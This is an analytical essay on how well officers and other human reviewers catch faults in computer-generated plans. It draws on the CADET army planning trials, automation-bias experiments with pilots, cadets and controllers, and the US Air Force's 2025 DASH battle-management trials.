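Requiring an officer's approval protects the reserve only if the officer notices what the program has done. Experienced officers reviewed CADET's plans in two trials. In one, senior officers graded plans without knowing how they had been made. In the other, at Fort Leavenworth, officers used the program to plan an operation. Reviewed CADET plans looked about as good as those a staff made without the program and took far less labour, but neither trial measured how many faults the reviewers caught.

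### The blind grading experiment

While building the program, CADET's developers interviewed experienced planners, who disagreed about its likely value. Some considered tactical planning more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Others expected CADET to help mainly novices, and still others thought its plans would be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. Kott and colleagues set up the grading experiment to address these doubts.

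The experimenters took five scenarios from Army exercises. All were brigade attacks, but they differed in terrain, forces and scheme of manoeuvre. For each scenario, the experimenters found the sketch the staff had used and the synchronization matrix the staff had written by hand. They then gave CADET the same sketches, without adapting its rules to the scenarios, and produced a second set of matrices. A retired Army officer, standing in for the user, reviewed CADET's plans. He spent about 20 minutes on each and changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries.

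The researchers then made two versions of each of the ten matrices to see whether appearance affected the grades. They corrected the spelling and standardised the abbreviations in the staffs' matrices to make them look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to CADET's to make them look human-made. This gave 20 packages, each with a sketch, a written statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

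Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four packages each. The researchers assigned the packages at random but never gave an officer two from the same scenario. Each officer gave a plan one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness and thoroughness, and compared it with the plans they usually saw. A grade of 5 meant the plan was typical of current practice.

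CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with standard deviations of about 2. Ground and colleagues report that CADET's plans scored higher than the staffs' plans in two scenarios, lower in two and the same in one. The averages for each style are below, and the two marked "about" are calculated from the other figures that Kott and colleagues report.

| | Human style | Machine style | Both styles |
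|---|---|---|---|
| Staffs' plans | 3.9 | About 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET's plans | About 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Kott and colleagues found no bias against plans that looked computerised. If anything, the judges preferred them, since the same staff plans scored about 1.1 grades higher on average after the researchers tidied them up. Each average comes from only about nine gradings, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a neat layout can make a plan seem more feasible than it is.

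The judges' preferences also worked against CADET. Some strongly disliked its large, detailed matrices, apparently because they assumed staff officers had wasted time writing them. Kott and colleagues suggest that showing less detail might have raised the program's grades.

### How much the grades can establish

Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time "without loss of quality", because the difference between 4.2 and 4.4 was statistically insignificant. But the trial was too small to rule out a large difference. Nine judges with four packages each made 36 gradings, or about 18 for each kind of plan. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is

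2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 1.4 grades. CADET's plans could have been anywhere from about 1.6 grades worse than the staffs' to 1.2 grades better. If they had been a full grade worse, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Narrowing the margin to half a grade would take about 250 gradings. These figures assume that the gradings were independent, which is only roughly true because each judge made four.

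The grades are also an uncertain measure of feasibility. Judges' comments on the same plan differed significantly, and the overall averages do not separate feasibility from completeness. The judges also credited CADET with foresight about the enemy that the system did not have.

A shortage of ammunition may have been especially hard to see in the packages. Kott and colleagues do not list a separate table of supplies and losses among the contents, and they gave CADET's matrices the same visual style as the staffs', which would probably have removed any red or black cells.

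The comparison was also uneven because an experienced retired officer spent 20 minutes improving each CADET plan, while nobody did the same for the staffs' plans. This suited the developers' purpose, since they intended CADET for use with a human planner, but it means the grade of 4.2 reflects both the program's work and the officer's. The judges did not grade any CADET plans before the officer's review, so it is unknown whether the review raised the grade, lowered it or made no difference.

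In a few cases the staff's written statement was missing, and the researchers reconstructed it from the sketch and the staff's finished matrix. Some of the staff's own decisions may have reached CADET this way. Kott and colleagues do not say how much detail they took from the matrices, so it is hard to tell whether this affected the results.

### The saving in time

The evidence that CADET saved labour is stronger, though the exact figure is uncertain. Kott and colleagues had no record of how long the five staffs had worked. Participants and observers of similar exercises estimated that four or five officers usually needed three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. CADET needed less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review, or 0.4 person-hours.

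| | Staff | CADET and reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, central estimate | 16 person-hours | 0.4 person-hours | 40 |
| Labour, range | 12–20 person-hours | 0.4 person-hours | 30–50 |
| Elapsed time | 3–4 hours | About 22 minutes | 8–11 |

Kott and colleagues describe the saving as almost two orders of magnitude, or nearly a factor of 100, but their own figures give a factor of 40. A commander's wait for a plan would shrink by less than that, because four or five officers working side by side finish sooner than one officer doing all their work.

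Kott and colleagues excluded the time needed to enter the outline from the 0.4 person-hours because they expected a future headquarters to receive its outlines in digital form. A staff that had to enter the outline itself would save less time.

### What 20 minutes of review could cover

The retired officer made few changes, which could mean either that CADET's plans were nearly right or that the officer missed most of what was wrong.

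Suppose a matrix has 500 entries. Changing 2 to 3 per cent means 10 to 15 edits. An officer who reads all 500 in 20 minutes has 2.4 seconds for each, enough to notice an odd entry but not to compare a battery's rounds with its tasks. At 30 seconds a check, the officer could examine only 40 entries in that time. Kott and colleagues do not report which entries the officer examined, what the edits were, or whether any of them removed a shortage.

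An edit rate does not measure how many faults remain in a plan. If an officer corrects 10 faulty entries in a plan of 500, the edit rate is 2 per cent whether the plan had 10 faults or 40, but in the second case 30 faults remain. Ground and colleagues suggest that a tool like CADET might provide "an 80% solution" in most situations, but they do not derive that figure from a count of correct and incorrect entries.

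A second reviewer working separately would have allowed a rough estimate of how many faults were missed. Suppose one officer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second officer found half of the faults on the first officer's list, so those 10 are probably about half of all the faults, for a total of about 20. Together the two officers found 16, so they missed about four. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both officers are likely to miss the same difficult faults.

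### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

The Fort Leavenworth trial came closer to real staff work. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes how the Army's battle laboratory there linked CADET to three other programs during the 2000 fiscal year. Officers drew their course of action in one program and wrote the accompanying statement in another. A third program merged the drawing and the statement, and CADET expanded the result into a detailed plan.

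Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part over three days. They had 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background. (Kott and colleagues later wrote that there were two teams of eight, but the original report describes eight officers in two groups of four.)

On the first day, the officers had four hours of training, and the experimenters then divided them into two groups of similar tactical and technical skill. On the second day, both groups planned the same operation, one by hand and one with the software. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a synchronization matrix for the one it judged best, detailed enough to carry out. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and planned a slightly different operation. They had no time limit.

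The officers who used CADET changed about 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in its matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan. But the same officers had trouble reading the matrix, so they may have left some entries unchanged because they did not understand them.

The four officers edited about five times as large a share of the entries as the retired officer did in the grading experiment. They may have found more to correct because four people can check more than one can. They had also devised the course of action themselves, so they could see where CADET had departed from what they meant. They may also have changed more entries out of preference. Rasch and colleagues do not separate corrections from preferences.

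After editing, the computer-aided plans compared favourably with the handmade ones. For example, Rasch and colleagues report that both groups' courses of action led to roughly the same estimates of mission time and friendly losses. Such a comparison could easily miss an ammunition shortage, because CADET's published loss formula doesn't take ammunition into account.

Observers timed each group, but Rasch and colleagues report only that course of action analysis "could potentially be shortened by several hours". The saving came from the detailed planning. Drawing the course of action on a computer could take as long as drawing it by hand.

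The officers also asked to enter the sketch and the statement in a single step, and they preferred one simple way of writing the statement to the flexible tool they had. They wanted the sketch and statement to update automatically when they edited the matrix. Without that, an officer who delayed an attack in the matrix would leave the old timing in the statement, and the next run of the program would start from that old timing.

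### The fears the experiment was meant to test

Rasch and colleagues listed five worries about planning software. The trial addressed some of them much better than others.

| Worry | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| Command would become slower and more rigid | Planning could be faster, but the officers did not carry out their plans |
| Officers would need long training and become software operators | Four hours of training was enough, and most of it covered workarounds for the crude links between programs |
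| Staffs would plan by the book and by numbers | The officers drew their own courses of action freely, and the plans seemed no less imaginative |
| Staffs would come to depend on computers that can fail in combat | Each group used the software for one day of planning, which is too short for dependence to develop |
| The enemy could predict the plans more easily | Rasch and colleagues saw no sign of this but do not describe an opposing team that tried to predict them |

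Rasch and colleagues write that the experiment "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of command, but also that they cannot claim statistical relevance, because they had time for too few repetitions and could not control for personalities. Swapping the groups complicated the results further, because by the third day each group was more used to working together, and the officers who planned by hand first had gone a day without using the software. The result on training is convincing, since all eight officers managed to operate the programs, but the results on imagination and predictability are more tentative.

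The five worries do not include the risk that an officer might approve a faulty plan. Rasch and colleagues wrote that CADET's output "still requires careful review and editing", but they did not test how well the officers reviewed it.

### What became of CADET

CADET's developers hoped that officers would eventually carry it on a rugged handheld computer and use it to write orders and revise plans during a battle. They built exploratory versions for robotic forces and for responding to terrorist attacks in cities. The main work on the program ended around 2002, and published accounts of it describe experiments and demonstrations.

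CADET lacked foresight, and Kott and Ownby add that it also made no allowance for emotions or for confusion in the chain of command. DARPA took up the lack of foresight in a new programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which ran from 2004 to 2008 according to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015). RAID was meant to predict the moves of irregular fighters in a city during the battle, and to detect when they were trying to deceive. The US Army and Marine Corps later adopted technology from the programme.

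*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a different kind of test by DARPA's researchers, using simulated battles against human opponents. The commander had RAID in some battles and four human experts in others, two in operations and two in intelligence. In the early experiments, the organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions and recommendations.

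A simulated battle tests advice by its results, whereas CADET's judges only read a document. If the simulation tracks ammunition, a unit that runs out will stop firing, however convincing its plan looked. But RAID replaced the four experts, so the comparison could not show how many of RAID's errors a staff would have caught.

### A trial of the review itself

Researchers in other fields have tested how well people review work by planting known faults in it, and the Army could have done the same with CADET. Logisticians would first take as long as they needed to find the shortages already in several CADET plans. The experimenters would then add ten more to each plan, including some that the program could not flag, such as a shortage hidden by a stock report that was too high. Each officer would review one plan with the program's flags visible and another with them hidden.

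Some plans would go unreviewed to an officer playing the commander, again with and without flags. This would show whether the officer acts on a red cell that no reviewer has explained. Judges would grade the reviewed and unreviewed versions to measure how much the review improved the plan.

Suppose the program can flag six of the ten planted shortages, and the trial produces these invented results for an average plan.

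| | Found among the six it can flag | Found among the four it cannot | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without flags | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer with flags | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The flags help the reviewer find two more shortages overall, but distract the reviewer from one they would otherwise have found. An edit rate would not measure either effect. The experimenters would also need to count the sound entries that officers changed for the worse. They would need to record whether officers fixed each shortage, accepted it or reported it to the commander, because an officer who finds a shortage and knowingly accepts the risk has not failed as a reviewer.

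The trial would need about 93 planted shortages reviewed with flags and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from five in ten to seven in ten. Ten officers could do this by reviewing two plans each, although differences in skill between officers would mean a few more were needed. At 20 minutes a plan, the reviews would take each officer 40 minutes, whereas Fort Leavenworth had eight officers for three days.

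## When reviewers accept a flawed recommendation

In similar experiments on other tasks, researchers gave computer advice, some of it wrong, to airline pilots, military cadets and operators of simulated robot vehicles, and recorded who followed it. A poor suggestion could change which information people looked at as well as what they chose, so a reviewer can study a plan closely and still approve it for a bad reason.

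### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Suppose CADET assigns a 250-round task to a battery with 150 rounds. A reviewer who sees both figures but approves the task because the program proposed it makes an error of commission. If the reviewer never looks at the battery's stock because no cell is red, the error is one of omission.

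Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, studied controllers whose software warned them of conflicts between aircraft. With reliable software, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect. It was marginally worse when the software missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, which is weak evidence that misses do more harm.

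People can also reject good advice from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

| | The recommendation is sound | The recommendation is flawed |
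|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Automation bias |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

An experiment has to count these outcomes separately, because an overall score can conceal that a reviewer never checks anything. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. A participant who always accepted it would be right 62.5 per cent of the time without detecting any faults, while one who always refused it would catch all three faults but also reject five good plans.

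### A risky route between two storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes the experiment that most resembles the review of a battle plan. In it, 30 pilots from eight major airlines had to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. They averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of ten. The first group drew its own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second group could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The third group had both tools and saw a route suggested by the computer as soon as each case began.

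One of the four cases included a flawed recommendation. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The storms could have grown and merged, but the program treated the weather forecast as certain. CADET makes a similar mistake when it plans for one enemy reaction and does not consider others.

| | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Saw a suggestion at the start |
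|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the computer's sound route in the first case | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the risky eastern route in the San Antonio case | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out routes in more than one direction in the San Antonio case | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion at the start still worked out at least one route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them found a western route, which was the better choice, but rejected it because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They fell back on the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was around the two storms. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was preferable.

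These pilots compared a fault they could see on the display with one they could not. A staff could make the same mistake when choosing between two courses of action. If the software marks an ammunition shortage in red for one but does not flag that the other depends on an unlikely enemy reaction, the staff may choose the second, even though ten truckloads of shells would have fixed the first.

The computer's recommendation also depended on the limits the pilot set. It proposed the risky eastern route when the pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, and a western route when the pilot allowed a little of each. The stricter limits looked safer but led to the more dangerous plan, because the program applied them to a forecast that might be wrong.

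Layton and colleagues stress that the suggestion led 40 per cent of one group to a poor plan. But one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion, and the groups were small. If the designs had made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot against four would still appear about 30 per cent of the time. The evidence that the design changed pilots' choices is much stronger in the first case, where the gap was two against nine, but all the routes chosen there were reasonable. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that suggestions influence choices, but weaker evidence of how often they lead experts into danger.

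### Forming a view before seeing the plan

In the first case, the pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg of the flight in turn, so they zoomed in on a junction where one leg passed close to the storm. Seeing the storm beside the leg led them to ask what would happen if it moved, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Nearly all the pilots in the other two groups looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

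Layton and colleagues argue that calling this "overreliance" explains very little. The pilots who drew routes may have trusted computers just as much, but their task made them look at the one place where the forecast mattered. The researchers themselves had failed to predict the effect in that case, and they took this as a reason to test designs on people rather than rely on general predictions.

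Letting pilots request the computer's route had much less effect than making them draw a route. In the first case, pilots who could request the computer's route chose it as often as those who saw it immediately, and in the San Antonio case they chose it almost as often.

However, pilots who drew their own routes sometimes chose poor ones. In another case, four of the ten pilots who did so went south around a storm into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. In the other two groups, nine and ten pilots took the faster northern route. In the San Antonio case, one pilot who drew a route went so far around the storms that the flight used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route. One pilot drew the risky eastern route, the worst choice, unaided.

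CADET's users or their commander have already drawn the outline, so they have a view of the strategy, but they have not worked out when each battery will run short of shells. A reviewer could form a view on the most important details before opening the plan, for instance by estimating when the guns will need more shells and which enemy move would do the most damage. This would take a few minutes, whereas writing the whole plan by hand would take hours. Layton and colleagues' results make the idea plausible, but their study did not test it.

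They suggested a different remedy, in which the computer would show its best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. They also proposed a warning for any route that passed too close to developing weather. But they cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes the computer displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

### Giving reasons

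Another common remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a model with three levels of explanation. The software can show its goal, its reasons for choosing an action, and the outcome it predicts, including how uncertain that prediction is.

Mercado and colleagues gave each participant eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. When the software was more transparent, participants performed better, trusted it more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times did not increase, although in earlier studies better explanations had taken people more time and effort.

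The kind of fault in this experiment may help explain the success. The software went wrong because it didn't account for outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander intended. If the software shows that it chose a road because it was fast, an operator who knows that the commander wants to stay hidden can see what the software left out. An explanation would help much less if the software's reasoning were sound but its figure for the fuel in a tank were wrong, because the operator would have nothing to compare the figure with.

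Wright and colleagues had less encouraging results. In two experiments, participants supervised a convoy of one manned ground vehicle, one unmanned ground vehicle and one drone. Software called RoboLeader suggested changing the route when something might be happening on the road ahead, and its suggestions were sometimes wrong. Participants also had to watch for targets and follow messages from their commander.

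In the first experiment, participants received information about events on their current route but not on the suggested one. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions complacently. Adding ambiguous information brought the complacency back, and they performed worse. In the second experiment, participants also received information about the suggested route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information again appeared to do harm, as participants performed worse and decided faster.

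A planning display could easily add this kind of ambiguity. If "70 per cent confidence" appears beside a delivery, the figure could refer to the number of shells, the arrival time or the safety of the road. A planner who cannot tell which may ignore the figure or take it as general reassurance. A planner could act on "The trucks will arrive between 1130 and 1300, and the guns need the shells by 1200", because it shows that the delivery may be up to an hour late.

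Wright and colleagues also point out a problem with calling people complacent. Participants who accept a bad suggestion may have stopped paying attention, or they may realise that they know too little to overrule it. A logistics officer who receives a plan without the stock reports behind it lacks the information to overrule it. Asking that officer to be more sceptical would do little good, but providing the reports might help.

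Even then, the officer has to work out what the reports mean. Wright and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which moderate automation improved people's awareness of the current situation but not their understanding of it. Similarly, an officer could know that the battery has 150 rounds without realising that the hill is at risk.

### Time pressure and "good enough"

Staff officers often have to choose between checking a plan and finishing it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied this choice in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, using a task close to military planning. Participants assigned cruise missiles on several ships to a list of missions, either by hand or with a program's help. The researchers analysed results from 16 people, most from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

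Each participant had five minutes to complete a plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders arrived with 90 seconds left and reversed the missions' priorities, so participants had to plan again. This pressure doubled the odds that people would use the program more often, although with so few participants the true increase could have been anywhere from 16 per cent to more than threefold. Participants' scores did not fall significantly.

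Some participants refused to use the program because the researchers had told them its plans were usually not the best possible. They tried to do better by hand and seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed. Others realised afterwards that they should have used the program but said they had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best score under time pressure trusted the program, accepted its plan as good enough, and then improved it by changing a pair of missile assignments.

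An experienced US Air Force officer in the experiment also accepted the program's plans as "good enough". This was reasonable because the program never broke a firm rule. It always matched each mission with a missile that had the right warhead and navigation equipment, so the worst result of accepting its plan was a lower score. CADET, however, can finish a plan in which a battery has no shells, so accepting its plans the same way can be dangerous. A planner who moves between programs needs to know which limits each one enforces.

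### Cadets and civilians

Training might help people decide when to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger, had attended university, and had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

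Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the public in 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio.) In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and algorithm aversion, and suggest that the cadets' military education and experience with AI may explain this.

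A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. People who are guessing have less reason to defend their first answer than people who can do the task. If skill at the task made the difference, an officer who is good at logistics would resist bad supply advice better than one who had taken a course on AI.

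The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. In the experiment, however, the well-tested advisers were no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. Officers who are told that planning software has passed its tests could likewise become more willing to accept a plan in a situation the tests did not cover.

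Layton and colleagues also found no apparent link between the airline pilots' performance and how much or what kind of flying they had done.

### Why a reliable program's faults are hard to catch

People who work with a program that rarely fails have less reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People may keep checking a program if its accuracy drops from time to time.

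Thorough checking is also harder to sustain when faults are rare. If a thorough check takes ten minutes and one plan in five has a serious fault, a reviewer spends 50 minutes checking for each faulty plan. If only one plan in 100 has a serious fault, the reviewer spends almost 17 hours. Few headquarters would keep checking that thoroughly, particularly during a battle.

A more reliable program can produce better results even if reviewers check its plans less carefully. Suppose an older program makes 20 faulty plans in every 100, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so four get through. A newer program makes five faulty plans in every 100, but reviewers catch only 40 per cent, so three get through. The newer program would be the worse choice only if reviewers caught fewer than 20 per cent of its faulty plans, or if the faults they missed were more serious.

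Reviewers also have to notice when a program becomes less reliable, for example because the force has moved to terrain that the program's rules handle badly. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people detect such a change. Sixty participants inspected phone screens for scratches with the help of software that began at either 75 or 90 per cent accuracy. In some sessions, its accuracy then fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each result and pressed a button when they believed the software had become less reliable.

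After 100 trials, a typical participant had an even chance of reporting a fall in accuracy of 2.5 points for the 75 per cent software and 4.6 points for the 90 per cent software. The next table shows how likely a typical participant was to report a fall within 100 trials, calculated from Tan and colleagues' fitted model.

| Actual fall in accuracy | Software began at 75 per cent | Software began at 90 per cent |
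|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People were slower to suspect the more reliable software after a small fall in accuracy, but they also wrongly suspected it much less often. Their lower rate of reports was therefore partly due to caution, not just a failure to notice the fall. A large fall was about equally obvious in both conditions. One reason may be that a fall from 90 to 80 per cent doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 75 to 65 per cent raises it by only two-fifths.

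After only 20 trials, accuracy had to fall by about 16 to 18 points before a typical participant had an even chance of reporting the drop. A staff may review only a handful of plans in an exercise, and it rarely learns as quickly as a screen inspector whether an entry was right. It could make up for this by keeping a shared record of every fault reviewers find, so that three small errors noticed by three officers can be recognized as a pattern. For the same reason, Tan and colleagues recommend that software display a summary of its past performance.

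### Why CADET's users stopped stepping through

Kott and colleagues observed that CADET's users stepped through its planning only a few times before letting it run to the end. The users had a good practical reason to stop stepping, because at ten tasks a step, a plan of 500 actions takes about 50 steps. Even at one minute a step, that is 50 minutes, longer than Kott and colleagues expected the whole job to take. They had also designed CADET mainly to produce fast, complete plans that users would edit afterwards, and they compared it to a spreadsheet that recalculates as soon as somebody changes a figure. The users were therefore working as the designers intended, and the officers at Fort Leavenworth still edited the finished matrix.

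But a few trouble-free sessions are poor evidence that a program is reliable. If one plan in ten has a serious fault, 73 per cent of users will see no faulty plan in their first three. If half of all plans have one, an eighth of users will see none. Even more users will notice no fault if they miss some of those they meet, as people who had trouble reading the matrix probably would. Kott and colleagues do not report whether users' confidence matched the quality of the plans.

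Users were sensible to stop stepping through every plan, but they may have had little basis for their confidence. A few sessions of stepping through plans may be enough to teach a user how the program works, but they cannot show that it will choose a believable enemy reaction in a mission it has not yet planned. Users should also lose that confidence when somebody changes the rules, which CADET allowed them to do in the field.

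A planner could step through only the parts of a plan where a hidden fault would do the most damage, such as the main attack, any enemy reaction and any task that uses a new rule. Pausing there might help in some of the same ways as drawing a route leg by leg, if the planner tries to predict the next step before looking at it. Just pressing a button to reveal ten more tasks would probably not be enough.

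### From cockpits and laboratories to a planning staff

Staff officers could be better or worse at catching faults than the people in these experiments. Layton and colleagues' pilots each worked alone, while several staff sections may see the same battle plan. A second reader could catch what the first missed, and Layton and colleagues proposed that pilots and airline dispatchers check each other's routes. But a logistics officer may assume a plan is sound because the operations officer has already approved it. None of these experiments measured how well a team reviews a plan.

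Staff officers usually have more time than the seven or ten seconds the cadets had, and they can telephone a battery to check its stock. The cadets' error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often officers would approve a bad supply plan. The cadet study is better evidence that people respond to what they are told about an adviser's testing. The missile experiment has a more realistic planning task, but Boussemart and colleagues point out that trained Navy planners might behave differently from their participants.

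Whether reviewers catch a fault also depends on where the evidence is. Layton and colleagues' pilots had weather maps in front of them that could reveal the fault in the computer's route. A plan doesn't show a shortage caused by an old stock report, so an officer has to look elsewhere to find it. Reviewers may therefore miss such faults more often than the pilots missed theirs, even if they are just as careful.

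The way the pilots came to accept the bad route is the result most likely to apply to military planning. Staff officers also compare a few imperfect plans on several criteria, and they see some faults more easily than others. They could accept a flawed plan in the same way without any special trust in computers, and they could do so with a colleague's plan as well.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thorough training for people who use AI decision support, official qualifications for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of their units. The flight-planning results suggest that tests for qualification and certification should include some sound plans that look odd and some plans with hidden faults, because an officer who approves everything would pass a test made only of good plans.

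## Faults without a flag in the US Air Force's planning trials

A plan can have a hidden fault because the software left out a factor, such as the weather. In the US Air Force's 2025 planning trials, some of the software's options failed for this kind of reason, and the software had no way to flag them.

### What software can and cannot mark

CADET can turn an ammunition cell red because it stores the stock, subtracts the rounds each task uses and compares the result with a limit. To flag a fault, a program needs both the relevant figure and a rule that uses it.

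| What the program has | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The figure and a rule that uses it | A battery has 150 rounds and its next task needs 250 | A red cell |
| The figure but no rule that uses it | The database contains a weather report, but the program chooses weapons without it | Nothing until somebody adds a rule |
| Neither | Nobody has entered the weather | Nothing until somebody adds the data and a rule |

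Lowering the warning threshold helps with shortages the software calculates, but not with factors it leaves out, such as cloud, because it has no score for them to compare with a threshold.

A planner working by hand can also forget the weather, but the Army's model matrix has a row for it, and an empty row is easy to see. A program that leaves out weather usually has no such row, so the omission is harder to notice.

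### DASH-2 and the infrared weapon

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing and testing tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each of the 2025 trials covered one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

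In DASH-2, held in July 2025, battle managers had to choose which weapon to use against a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools that gave the managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials, described the results that September. People working without the tools produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the software's options were not viable. Claude said the two-week schedule had left no time to build in all the checks.

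Claude described a fault in which the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Cloud can block infrared, so the weapon might never find its target. Although the headline refers to hallucinations, the software did not invent this weapon. The weapon exists, may be available and may have the range, so an officer who checks only those points will approve it.

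Claude did not say how many options had such faults. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, by Deb Henley of its public affairs staff, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

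Both accounts can be true, because the software could match people and still produce many options that would fail if people's options were wrong just as often. Henley also reports that the tools generated 30 times as many options as people did, so at an equal error rate they would have produced 30 times as many faulty ones.

The figure for the algorithm change is more useful to a reviewer. Raising validity from 70 to over 90 per cent would remove more than two-thirds of that tool's faulty recommendations, so most of them probably had the same cause. A reviewer who finds one fault should check the other options for it before looking for new kinds. The Air Force has not said what the change was, so it may have had nothing to do with weather. The figure is also a projection for problems the team had already seen, and a different scenario could expose another omission.

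The published figures differ. According to Claude's, the software was 120 times as fast as people and produced about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many. The two sets of figures may measure different things, such as the software alone and a battle manager using it.

### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

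DASH-3 began in September 2025, and the Air Force published its results in January 2026. This time the tools had to build whole courses of action, adding the tankers, jammers and other support that a main attack needs. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem, which ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce options in under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent. Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. Fuel is one of the supplies that concern a logistics officer, but Henley does not explain whether the tools flagged a fuel shortage or left out options that had one.

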